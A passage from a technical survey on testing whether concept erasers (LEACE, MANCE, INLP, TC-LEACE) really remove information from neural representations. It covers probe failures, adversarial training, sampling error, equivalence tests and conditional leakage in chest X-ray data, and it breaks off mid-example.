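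The assumption that U and Z are independent is also unrealistic for data such as biographies, where profession is related to gender. The researchers varied this dependence in a simulation with a four-valued concept. A neural probe stayed at chance throughout, so violating the assumption did not cause leakage in that simulation. It did remove useful information, because the part of U related to the concept became harder to recover as the dependence grew.

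MANCE follows the gradient of a neural probe rather than estimating a dependence measure. In each of 60 rounds, it keeps only the part of the gradient along the main directions in which the nearest unedited representations vary. It then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. The strongest version, MANCE++, first uses LEACE to equalise the classes' means, then removes the two directions in which their covariances differ most.

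Avitan and colleagues tested these methods on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), gender and safety from each model, giving 39 settings. The table shows the average distance from the majority baseline, in percentage points, under three limits on how much accuracy a probe for a control concept, such as profession, may lose. The number in brackets is how many settings the eraser kept within the limit. IGBP is the gradient method from *Shielded Representations*.

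| Eraser | Up to 1 point lost | Up to 3 points lost | Up to 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 (38) | 19.0 (39) | 19.0 (39) |
| INLP | 15.2 (36) | 15.6 (37) | 16.0 (39) |
| IGBP | 11.5 (38) | 11.5 (39) | 11.5 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.7 (33) | 0.1 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

Results varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. For sycophancy, linear erasure alone brought the nonlinear probe to chance. For gender, the probe was still 14.8 points above the baseline after LEACE and the removal of the two covariance directions, and the later rounds of MANCE++ reduced this gap to 1.0. For safety, leakage fell from 11.5 to 0.2 points.

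These results show that LEACE and IGBP leave a lot of information that a nonlinear probe can use. The near-zero values for MANCE++ are weaker evidence, because they all come from one kind of small neural probe, measured at the editing step where that probe came closest to chance. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, whereas the probe that guides MANCE has 512 units and trains for 800. Avitan and colleagues describe their leakage figures as measurements under a fixed protocol, not as guarantees.

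### Why a nonlinear probe can miss a concept

Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of Obliviator that used a single encoder with four hidden layers and no further rounds. Their neural probes performed at chance on its output, which would normally suggest successful erasure, but an SVM with a Gaussian kernel was about 80 per cent accurate. When the researchers applied Obliviator's feature step to reduce the number of dimensions and trained the neural probes again, the probes roughly matched the SVM. The feature step could not have added information about the concept, so the original output must have contained it. The researchers attribute the earlier failure to the difficulty of training the probes. The probes' limited capacity may also have contributed, since the feature step did some of the computation for them.

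Simai and colleagues report a similar case with toxicity in a language model. They applied MiMiC, which matches the means and covariances of two classes with an invertible affine map, and trained new probes on the result. The probes were 71.3 per cent accurate, about the same as the 71.4 per cent they could have reached from the topic of the text alone. After the researchers undid the map, new probes reached 84.9 per cent. Undoing an invertible map cannot add information, so the first probes had missed much of what was there. A tester who relied on them might have concluded that almost no information about toxicity was left beyond what the topic reveals.

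A null result from a nonlinear probe may therefore reflect the probe's limits. One possible limit is capacity, which a tester can examine by enlarging the probe until its accuracy stops improving. But larger probes do not always recover more. Akbari and colleagues also tried a network with five hidden layers and several random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), and these recovered less than their original combination of smaller networks and SVMs.

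Optimisation failure is harder to rule out because a neural probe can get stuck during training, so the tester should try several starting points and learning rates. The tester should also rescale the inputs, because an eraser may have shrunk the directions that carry the concept. In the four-point example with d = 0.1, dividing by the standard deviation would restore the original separation.

The probe's accuracy on its training data may also help. Akbari and colleagues argue that if a flexible probe cannot fit the training labels, the classes probably overlap. During erasure with the full version of Obliviator, the training accuracy of their five-layer network fell almost to chance. This is informative only if the optimiser works, since a badly trained network will also fail to fit its training data. Training the same network on the unedited representations with random labels would be a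 useful comparison. If it can fit those labels but not the real ones after erasure, the edited representation is a more likely cause than the network's size, though input scale could still matter.

Sample size limits nonlinear probes more than linear ones. A representation with 768 entries has 295,296 squares and products of two entries, and about 76 million distinct products of three. If the concept depends on only a few of these, a general-purpose probe may need a very large training set to find them. Avitan and colleagues stopped their preprocessing at covariances because they could not reliably estimate higher-order statistics from about 7,000 examples, and a tester with that much data faces the same difficulty. Measuring a probe's accuracy precisely also takes many test examples. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, about 10,000 are needed to bring two standard errors down to one percentage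 point.

Using several families of probe also helps, because they fail in different ways. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel compare each input with nearby training examples, neural networks learn their own features, and decision trees split on one entry of the representation at a time. The tester can choose the best probe on validation data and score it once on the test set, which avoids picking a probe that did well on the test set by chance.

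Different measures can disagree even for the same type of probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the help of a probe, which is higher when the concept is harder to learn. On the biographies, the probe predicted gender less accurately after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (54.1 per cent) than after FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser (58.8 per cent). But by description length, gender was harder to learn after FaRM (236.9 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (193.5 kilobits).

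### Positive controls with a planted signal

A positive control checks whether a test can detect a concept known to be present. The simplest control is to run the probe on the original representation, but this may be too easy. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, the sigmoid probe was more than 99 per cent accurate before erasure, so it would have passed this control. After erasure, it scored 49 per cent with every eraser in the table, while a polynomial probe still scored 98 per cent. Because an eraser removes the easiest signal first, a control should test whether the probe can find the kind of signal that might remain.

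To create such a control, a tester can give each erased representation a random label, then alter some of the representations to encode their labels. For example, the tester can pick two entries and centre them so that positive and negative values are equally common. In a fraction q of the representations, the tester then flips the sign of one entry where necessary, so that the product of the two entries has the same sign as the label (+1 or −1). A linear probe should find little or nothing about the label, while a classifier that uses the product will have an accuracy of (1 + q)/2.

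If the probes detect this signal at q = 0.2 but not at q = 0.1, they can find leakage of 10 percentage points in this form but may miss leakage of 5. This gives the null result a detection limit. The limit depends on the form of the signal, so it helps to plant several kinds. If the eraser keeps the number of dimensions unchanged, one realistic option is to add back a small fraction of the difference between the original and erased vectors, using the real labels.

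### Could the probe be computing the concept itself?

A common objection to powerful probes is that they may learn to compute the concept themselves. A large network trained on the raw text of biographies can learn to predict gender, but this doesn't show that some other model represents gender. The objection is reasonable when the question is what a model has already computed, and it is one reason interpretability researchers often use simple probes.

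The objection that a powerful probe may do much of the computation itself has less force against a test of erasure, because the probe still has to start from the erased representation. If that representation is independent of the concept, no function of it can beat a constant guess on new data. A large probe can memorise its training examples, but this won't help with unrelated held-out inputs. If the probe reliably beats a constant guess on those inputs, the representation still contains information about the concept, even if extracting it took a long computation.

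The remaining part of the objection concerns which predictors matter. A representation that contains an encrypted copy of the label is not independent of the concept, but nobody without the key could feasibly read the label. If erasure is meant to stop a linear output layer from using gender, a deep probe's success may not matter, but any successful probe counts when the aim is to protect against someone who has the representations and plenty of computing power. V should therefore include the predictors available to the people and systems that will receive the representation.

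The probe may also be predicting the concept from related information that the eraser was meant to keep. For example, it may be predicting gender from profession. Full independence would then require removing some of that related information too, and whoever specifies the erasure has to decide whether that is acceptable.

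## What makes a check independent of the eraser

The researchers who build an eraser usually test it too, and their choices can favour it without any intent to mislead. Checks vary in how independent they are of the eraser. At a minimum, the tester trains a new probe after the eraser is finished, so that the eraser cannot have been adapted to it. Testing on separate data guards against an eraser that works only on the examples used to fit it. A probe from a different family may find signals that the kind of probe used to build the eraser cannot represent. Fixing the decision rule in advance stops the tester from picking whichever score, layer or stopping point looks best. A different analyst or organisation has less reason to want the eraser to pass, and is less likely to repeat its designers' mistakes.

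### An adversary at chance, a new probe above it

Retraining the probe can change the result even when nothing else changes. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative while hiding the author's race. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they deleted from the text, and used dialect as a proxy for race. Both labels were evenly split, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

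An encoder, here a small recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier predicted sentiment from this vector, and another, the adversary, was trained to predict race. The adversary minimised its loss, L_race, while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimised L_sentiment − L_race. A higher L_race therefore lowered the encoder's loss.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50 per cent and stayed there; after 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from the encoder's vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets, but its accuracy was 56.0 per cent. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference. On another 166,000 tweets not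 used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent.

They repeated the experiment with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, and with the tweeter's gender and age as the concepts to erase. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50 per cent every time. The table gives the attacker's accuracy.

| Task and hidden attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
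|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the original 10.1 points of leakage. A tester who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that the training had removed nearly all the leakage.

Overfitting could have produced this gap if the encoder had removed the information from the training tweets but not from the others. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90 per cent of the training tweets and scored them on the remaining 10 per cent. The attackers were 58.1 to 64.3 per cent accurate, so the information remained even in tweets that the encoder had trained on.

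No configuration of the adversary removed all the leakage. Widening it from 300 hidden units to up to 8,000 did not reduce the leakage of race in the sentiment task. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an adversary's score needs checking with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. Later work has adopted this practice, including Avitan and colleagues' tests of MANCE.

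### How an encoder can beat its adversary and keep the information

An adversary can fail because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose the concept z is +1 or −1 equally often, and the encoder outputs the number h = az. The adversary multiplies h by a weight w and guesses that z is the sign of wh. Since wh = awz, the adversary is right about every input when aw is positive and wrong about every input when aw is negative.

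The adversary's loss falls as aw grows, so the adversary changes w to increase aw while the encoder changes a to reduce it. With equal learning rates and very small steps,

da/dt = −sw and dw/dt = sa

where s is a positive number that depends on the current loss. It follows that a² + w² never changes, so the point (a, w) moves around a circle. The encoder keeps reversing the sign of its signal, and the adversary keeps adjusting too late. If the circle is small, the adversary is right about half of the time over a full cycle. Yet a is zero only for an instant, twice per cycle. If training stops at any other moment, a new probe fitted to the frozen encoder can read z perfectly.

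In a real network, the signal may be spread over many directions, each at a different point in such a cycle, which could keep the adversary near chance throughout. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs, but this didn't help. A restarted adversary still has to learn from a changing encoder, whereas an attacker can train on fixed vectors for as long as necessary.

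They also found signs that rare words were another cause. They ran the race experiment ten times and compared tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly with tweets that split the attackers evenly. The words in the correctly classified tweets were rarer in the training data. A rare word can strongly indicate a group but appear too seldom for training to neutralise it.

### Validation probes

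In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked edits using different probes and different data from those used to make the edits. Interpretability researchers use such edits to find out whether a model relies on a concept. The results are hard to interpret unless the edit has changed that concept thoroughly and left other concepts alone.

Their test case was BERT's choice between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and were meant to leave the number of the other noun ("keys") intact. They used 40 per cent of the sentences to fit the edits, another 40 per cent to train validation probes, which judge the edits, and the remaining 20 per cent for the final scores. They also subsampled the probes' training data to make the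 number of one noun independent of the number of the other, because a probe for the subject's number could otherwise learn to rely partly on the other noun.

Completeness measures how far an edit has removed the target concept. For a concept with k values,

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(P, U)

P is the validation probe's predicted distribution after the edit, and U gives every value the same probability. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. If it gives "singular" a probability of 0.5, completeness is 1.

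Selectivity measures how little the edit has changed a concept that it should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from P_before. If the probability that the other noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is low if either of them is low.

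In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. Another linear eraser, RLACE, did slightly worse. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the representation towards the opposite value, had a completeness of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.83. No method was reliable in every layer, so a good score in one layer is weak evidence about another. Nonlinear edits that follow a probe's gradient scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did in layers 10 to 12.

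These scores can overstate erasure because the validation probes never train on edited representations. An eraser could rotate every vector so that the concept lies along a direction the probe doesn't use. Completeness would then be high, although a new probe trained on the rotated vectors could recover the concept as easily as before. The scores show whether a readout that worked before the edit still works, which matters when the rest of the model stays frozen. Testing whether another readout can be learned requires training a new probe on the edited representations.

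Low completeness can also be misleading. About 70 per cent of the test sentences have singular subjects, so a new probe trained on representations with no information about number would learn to give "singular" a probability of about 0.7 every time, which gives a completeness of only 0.6. Canby and colleagues note that the label distribution is the right target when the aim is to protect an attribute from newly trained probes. They also suggest that INLP and RLACE may score badly partly because their edited vectors are unlike any in the validation probes' training data.

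### Sampling error

A new probe's accuracy on separate data is still an estimate. If its true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this. With balanced classes and p near one half, 2,400 examples give a margin of 2.0 percentage points, and 300 give 5.7.

Those are the sizes of the test sets for text and images in the MANCE experiments. Avitan and colleagues counted a text setting as "at chance" if the probe's accuracy was within 0.5 points of the majority baseline, a quarter of the margin. Suppose a probe has no information and guesses at random on 2,400 balanced examples. Its accuracy will fall within 0.5 points of 50 per cent only about 39 per cent of the time. With 300 examples, the figure is about 14 per cent. If the probe's true leakage is 2 points, it will still meet the criterion about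 7 per cent of the time with 2,400 examples. The criterion thus rejects many complete erasures and accepts some incomplete ones. (A probe that gives every input the majority answer matches the baseline exactly, so some scores of zero may just mean that the probe learned nothing.)

Avitan and colleagues reported each method at the editing step where its test-set leakage was closest to zero. This choice biases the reported leakage toward zero. Suppose they chose from ten steps, each with a true leakage of 2 points. If the measurement errors were independent, at least one step would appear to be at chance about half the time. In practice, all the steps share the same test examples, so the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Averaging over 39 settings reduces the random error but does not remove this bias.

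The remedy is to choose the step on one set and measure leakage on another. Each text setting already had 2,400 validation examples, used only to decide when to stop training the probes. Choosing the step on these examples would have left the test set for a single, unbiased measurement.

The formula for the standard error also assumes independent examples. The gender and age labels in Elazar and Goldberg's study came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If 10,000 test tweets came evenly from all of them, each user would supply about 23. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the probe's errors on tweets by the same user would make those 10,000 tweets only as informative as about 3,100 independent ones. When the label describes a person, the tester should put all of that person's data in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe may succeed by recognising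 individuals.

### Showing that leakage is small

To support a claim of erasure, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data contradict the assumption that leakage is at least as large as some margin. Testers often conclude instead that a concept is gone because the probe's accuracy does not differ significantly from chance, but a small test set makes that result likely even when leakage is substantial.

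With a margin of one percentage point, the usual procedure is to compute a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the probe's accuracy and chance. The test passes if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1 points. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate. The lower limit matters because accuracy below chance can also be a sign of remaining information.

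The next table shows what can be established with different test sets when the classes are balanced. The last column gives the smallest margin the test could support if the probe's measured accuracy were exactly 50 per cent.

| Test examples | 95% margin of error | Smallest margin the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
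| 21,400 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

With 2,400 examples, no result could show that leakage is below one point. At least 6,800 examples are necessary, and even then the measured accuracy would have to be almost exactly at chance. To have an 80 per cent probability of passing when true leakage is zero, the test needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 21,400

The number 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate and 1.282 from the 80 per cent probability of passing. The margin appears squared in the denominator, so halving it requires four times as many examples. With a one-point margin, the test needs about 62,000 examples to have the same chance of passing if the true leakage is half a point instead of zero.

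A tester who uses several probes can require the eraser to pass all of them. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because each additional probe only makes passing harder. The bound still applies only to the probes in the test.

### Probes that score below chance

A binary probe that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right, since anyone can swap its two answers. Replacing every representation h with −h would turn a linear probe that is 93 per cent accurate, with its threshold at zero, into one that is 7 per cent accurate, without removing any information. Elazar and Goldberg recognised this when they reported two attackers with accuracies of 42.8 and 43.7 per cent, and noted that scores below 50 per cent are as informative as those above. (With more than two classes, swapping is not enough, but a probe that reliably avoids the right answer still helps by ruling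 out one option.)

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tried to remove the traces that memorised texts, such as software licences, leave in language models. Their probe distinguishes memorised texts from altered versions with the same opening but a different ending. To test whether different texts leave a common trace, they trained the probe on all the memorised texts but one and tested it on the one left out. Their eraser repeatedly fits such a probe, takes the direction of its weights, and trains the model to give the original and altered versions the same value along that direction.

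In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, the probe's accuracy fell from a peak of 92.9 per cent to 7.1 per cent in the deepest layers. The May 2026 version of the paper presents accuracy below chance as successful erasure. But swapping the probe's answers would raise its accuracy on the same test from 7.1 to 92.9 per cent.

The low score might also come from leaving one text out. Let d₁ to d₇ be the differences, along the probe's direction, between the original and altered versions of seven texts. If an edit makes these differences add up to zero, the average of any six is −1/6 of the seventh, so a probe trained on six texts learns the wrong sign for the one left out. Something similar can happen when the eraser is fitted on both the probe's training and test examples. If this explains the low score, the swapped probe might not work on new texts. Training and testing a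 probe on texts that the eraser never used can distinguish this effect from a trace that the edit has merely reversed.

Rupa and Andy fitted new probes to the edited activations. With one variant of their method, the probe aligned with the edit was 7 per cent accurate, but a newly fitted linear probe reached about 70 per cent. They then extended the method to fit a new probe after each edit and remove its direction too. After they had removed six directions, a new linear probe was at most 52 per cent accurate in any of the six layers. This is better evidence of erasure than a score below chance. But the extended method uses newly fitted linear probes to choose what to remove, so an independent check would need another kind of probe and other texts. The experiment also used only 24 memorised texts and 24 others. If each text counts as one independent case, the 95 per cent margin of error on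 the accuracy is about 14 percentage points.

One simple correction is to report the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the probe's accuracy. This score can't fall below 50 per cent, so a probe with no information scores above 50 per cent on average, by about 4 points with 100 test examples. The tester should therefore compare the corrected score with scores from shuffled labels, calculated in the same way. Correcting an old probe's score doesn't replace refitting the probe, since the edit may have moved the concept to a direction that the old probe ignores.

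### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Before seeing any results, the tester can write down the layers, the types of probe, how to tune them, the data split, the score and the largest acceptable leakage. The limit on leakage needs a justification. Rupa and Andy tested their original method with six other probes, including two neural networks, and accepted accuracies of up to 72 per cent. The highest accuracy in the relevant layers of Pythia-70M was 71 per cent, which is within their limit but would be 21 points above chance on a balanced two-class task.

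A rule fixed in advance can still use a poor measure. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* describes such a case, in which a model had memorised planted secrets and the chosen measure was its average loss on the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments). In one experiment, this loss hardly changed although the model recalled the exact secret less often, because the damage affected later tokens. Recording other measures too is therefore useful, as long as the tester says beforehand which one decides the result. If the measures disagree, the tester can investigate why and set a better rule for a new test on new data.

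### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can choose its own inputs, probes and decision rule only if the developer gives it enough access. To run a probe, it needs activations from both the original and the edited model on inputs it has chosen and labelled itself. The original model serves as the positive control. If the developer chooses the inputs, the evaluator cannot tell whether the eraser works on a different population. The evaluator also needs a list of the data used to fit the eraser, so it can keep its own data separate.

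Probing later layers also requires a way to insert edited activations into the model, and fine-tuning recovery requires the weights of both models or a way to train them. A developer could run the evaluator's code on its own machines instead of handing over the weights. The evaluator would then need a way to confirm that the code ran on the right model and returned complete results.

Some developers already give outsiders access to unreleased models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that the models write while reasoning. Evaluators can use outputs and chains of thought for behavioural tests, but they need access to activations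 to train probes.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Evaluators can fully test an eraser under such arrangements only if they may read activations, fine-tune the model and publish the result if the eraser fails.

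## Correlated concepts and leakage within groups

A probe's success is harder to interpret when the concept Z is associated with another variable W that the representation should keep, as gender is with profession in the biographies. An eraser meant for gender may remove profession instead, or it may reduce a probe to chance accuracy over the whole population while gender can still be predicted among people in the same profession.

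He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring Z. Imputation uses only the association between W and Z, so anyone who knows W can do it without the representation. Conditional leakage is the additional information the representation gives about Z among inputs with the same value of W. If the recipients of a representation are meant to learn W, imputation is unavoidable, so a test of the eraser should measure conditional leakage.

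### How much the permitted variable gives away

Suppose W and Z each have two values, and let β be the share of inputs with W = 1 among those with the concept, π₁, minus the share among those without it, π₀. Someone who knows only W can use it as a score for Z. In a random pair of inputs, one with the concept and one without, W ranks the first higher with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and ties with probability π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀). Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2. If β is negative, reversing the score helps, so the most that W alone can achieve is

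AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

He and colleagues applied this to 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares representations of the images so that others can detect pneumothorax (W), a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube (Z), which would reveal past treatment. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so the two are strongly associated. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 show a pneumothorax, which gives π₁ = 0.88. Among the images without a tube, π₀ is 0.11, so β is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

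If the representation adds no information about Z beyond what W provides, no probe for Z can exceed this ceiling, even with W as an extra input. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but one below it does not rule leakage out. In the X-ray data, only about a fifth of the pairs that make up the AUROC compare patients with the same diagnosis, so a probe can do well on those pairs and still have a modest overall score.

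### Why an eraser cannot satisfy both conditions

An eraser might achieve linear guardedness over the whole population or within each group defined by W. He and colleagues prove that it cannot achieve both if W and Z are associated and a linear model can still predict W.

Let q be the share of inputs with W = 1. For each value w of W, let c_w be the covariance between the representation E and Z in that group, r_w the share of the group that has the concept, and ν_w the group's mean representation. The law of total covariance states that

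Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(ν₁ − ν₀)

The first two terms average the covariance within the groups. The last term arises because the groups differ both in their mean representation and in how common the concept is.

Guardedness over the whole population makes the left side zero, and guardedness within both groups makes c₀ and c₁ zero, so the last term must also be zero. Then either r₁ = r₀, which means W and Z are independent, or ν₁ = ν₀, which means no linear model can predict W better than a constant. Therefore, if W and Z are correlated, an eraser that hides Z from linear probes overall but keeps a linear signal for W must leave a linear signal for Z within at least one group.

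The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. Suppose the representation is independent of Z, both overall and within each group. Then its distribution among inputs with the concept is a mixture of its distributions for W = 0 and W = 1, and its distribution among the other inputs is a mixture of the same two in different proportions. The mixtures can match only if the two distributions are identical, which means the representation contains no information about W.

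Deliberately preserving the task signal does not help either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE by also requiring the covariance between the representation and W to stay unchanged. By the formula above, this guarantees leakage within a group whenever W and Z are associated. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear probes performed almost the same after either method, differing by at most 0.009.

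Which condition to give up depends on the purpose. Within-group erasure suits a hospital that shares images for diagnosis. Someone who wants a model's average score to be equal for men and women needs the population-level condition and has to accept losing some information about W.

### A concept that is readable only with W

Conditional leakage can also occur when W and Z are independent. Let both be fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the representation hold R = W XOR Z, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. If R = 1, the pair (W, Z) is equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0). If R = 0, it is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1). Either way, Z is still a fair coin flip, so no probe trained on R alone can beat chance at predicting Z.

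Anyone who knows W can work out Z exactly from R, because R equals Z when W = 0 and 1 − Z when W = 1. The representation gives 0 bits of information about Z by itself and 1 bit in combination with W.

Adding W to a probe's inputs may not reveal this. R and W are each uncorrelated with Z, so by the theorem on equal class means, a logistic regression on both always predicts a probability of one half. Using R as a score for Z gives an AUROC of 1 in the group W = 0 and 0 in the group W = 1, for an average of 0.5. A tester should therefore train a separate probe in each group, or a nonlinear probe on both inputs, and report the result for every group.

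*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a general measure, which trains one probe on W with zeros in place of the representation and another on W with the real representation, then subtracts the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's. The difference estimates the conditional V-information that the representation adds to W. In this example it is 0 for linear probes and 1 bit for any probe class that can multiply R by W.

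### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained chest-tube probes on a second and scored them on a third. They gave some probes only the representation and others the diagnosis as well. They scored the probes that had the diagnosis by conditional AUROC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis. They also proposed TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that targets the leakage within groups. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Except in the linear rows, the chest-tube results come from either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

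| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the release passes two common audits. A linear probe on the eraser's own data scores exactly 0.5, as it must, and the best probe on new patients scores 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. The images still reveal more about treatment than the diagnosis does, which a tester relying on these audits might miss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC is 0.771 (95 per cent interval 0.744 to 0.797). When the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis, 97.5 per cent of the results were below 0.578.

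Most of this leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not guaranteed to remove. The linear part, 0.606, could come from estimation error, so He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the images to be released. After LEACE, linear probes given the diagnosis scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. So part of the linear leakage comes from the population-level target itself.

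LEACE also damaged the diagnosis, lowering the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176. LEACE makes the average representation the same for patients with and without a tube, so any linear score for pneumothorax must also have the same average in both groups, although 88 per cent of patients with a tube have the condition and only 11 per cent of those without one do. This can result in patients with tubes getting lower scores than their lungs warrant. After LEACE, the linear probe ranked a pneumothorax without a tube above an image with neither 81 per cent of the time, but a pneumothorax with a tube only 61 per cent of the time.

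The size of this cost is predictable. Assume that the score follows a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in all four combinations of W and Z, and separates the diagnoses by Δ standard deviations whether or not there is a tube. For positive β, the AUROC between positive cases with the concept and negative cases without it falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.62. A version of this formula that allows for unequal separations and uses only measurements from before erasure predicted the loss on CelebA to within about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, but the actual loss was 0.128. LEACE equalised the means less exactly on new patients in that dataset.

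### Erasing within groups

TC-LEACE computes c₀ and c₁, the covariances within each group, and removes both directions after whitening. It does not target the part of the covariance that comes from the difference between the groups. Fitting requires labels for both W and Z, but the result is one affine map that the hospital can apply to any image without knowing its diagnosis. On the fitting data, the map gives linear guardedness within each group.

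On the X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear loss of diagnostic AUROC from 0.176 with LEACE to 0.042, and conditional leakage was about the same. An audit of the whole population would have wrongly ranked TC-LEACE as the worse eraser (0.857 compared with 0.804, where lower is better), because TC-LEACE keeps the association that the diagnosis already reveals.

Nonlinear probes could still detect the concept after TC-LEACE, and the method needs enough examples of every combination of attributes. Only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction well in 768 dimensions. Linear probes in that group scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE, slightly higher than the 0.608 after LEACE. The medical evidence comes from a single pair of attributes.

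Across the CelebA pairs, |β| ranged from 0 to 0.68. After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900 depending on the image encoder, so LEACE left 91 to 97 per cent of the original conditional leakage. But most of these pairs are only weakly associated, and AUROCs for the whole population were on average 0.003 higher than the conditional ones. A nonlinear probe without W would therefore have detected nearly all of this leakage. The leakage that linear probes could detect grew with the association, as the theorem predicts. With the encoder CLIP, linear probes given W had an average AUROC of 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third.

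TC-LEACE's advantage was also limited to strongly associated pairs. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the task loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between images with different values of Z. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

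A poorly chosen target can even increase leakage. He and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, using each image's own tube label. Much of that difference reflects the diagnosis. Among patients who all have a pneumothorax, the subtraction moves only those with tubes towards the healthy images, so a probe can use the shift to identify them. The conditional AUROC of a neural probe rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical model.

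### Why probes rely on correlated features

Erasers that use a probe to find the concept have a related problem, because the probe may also use features of W. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when those features don't make the probe more accurate. They assumed that separate entries of the representation hold the concept's features and the task's features, and that the concept's features alone allow perfect accuracy. A probe's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest input. A linear probe that maximises its margin will still use the task's features if these correctly separate the inputs nearest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only the concept's features. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the same direction as the max-margin probe when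 a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

For example, suppose a representation has two entries, the first depending only on the concept and the second only on the task. In 90 per cent of cases, inputs with the concept are at (1, 1) and inputs without it are at (−1, −1). In the other 10 per cent, the association is reversed, and inputs are at (3, −1) with the concept and at (−3, 1) without it. The first entry identifies the concept perfectly, with a margin of 1. The sum of the two entries also identifies it perfectly, with a larger margin of √2 ≈ 1.41. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives both entries equal weight.

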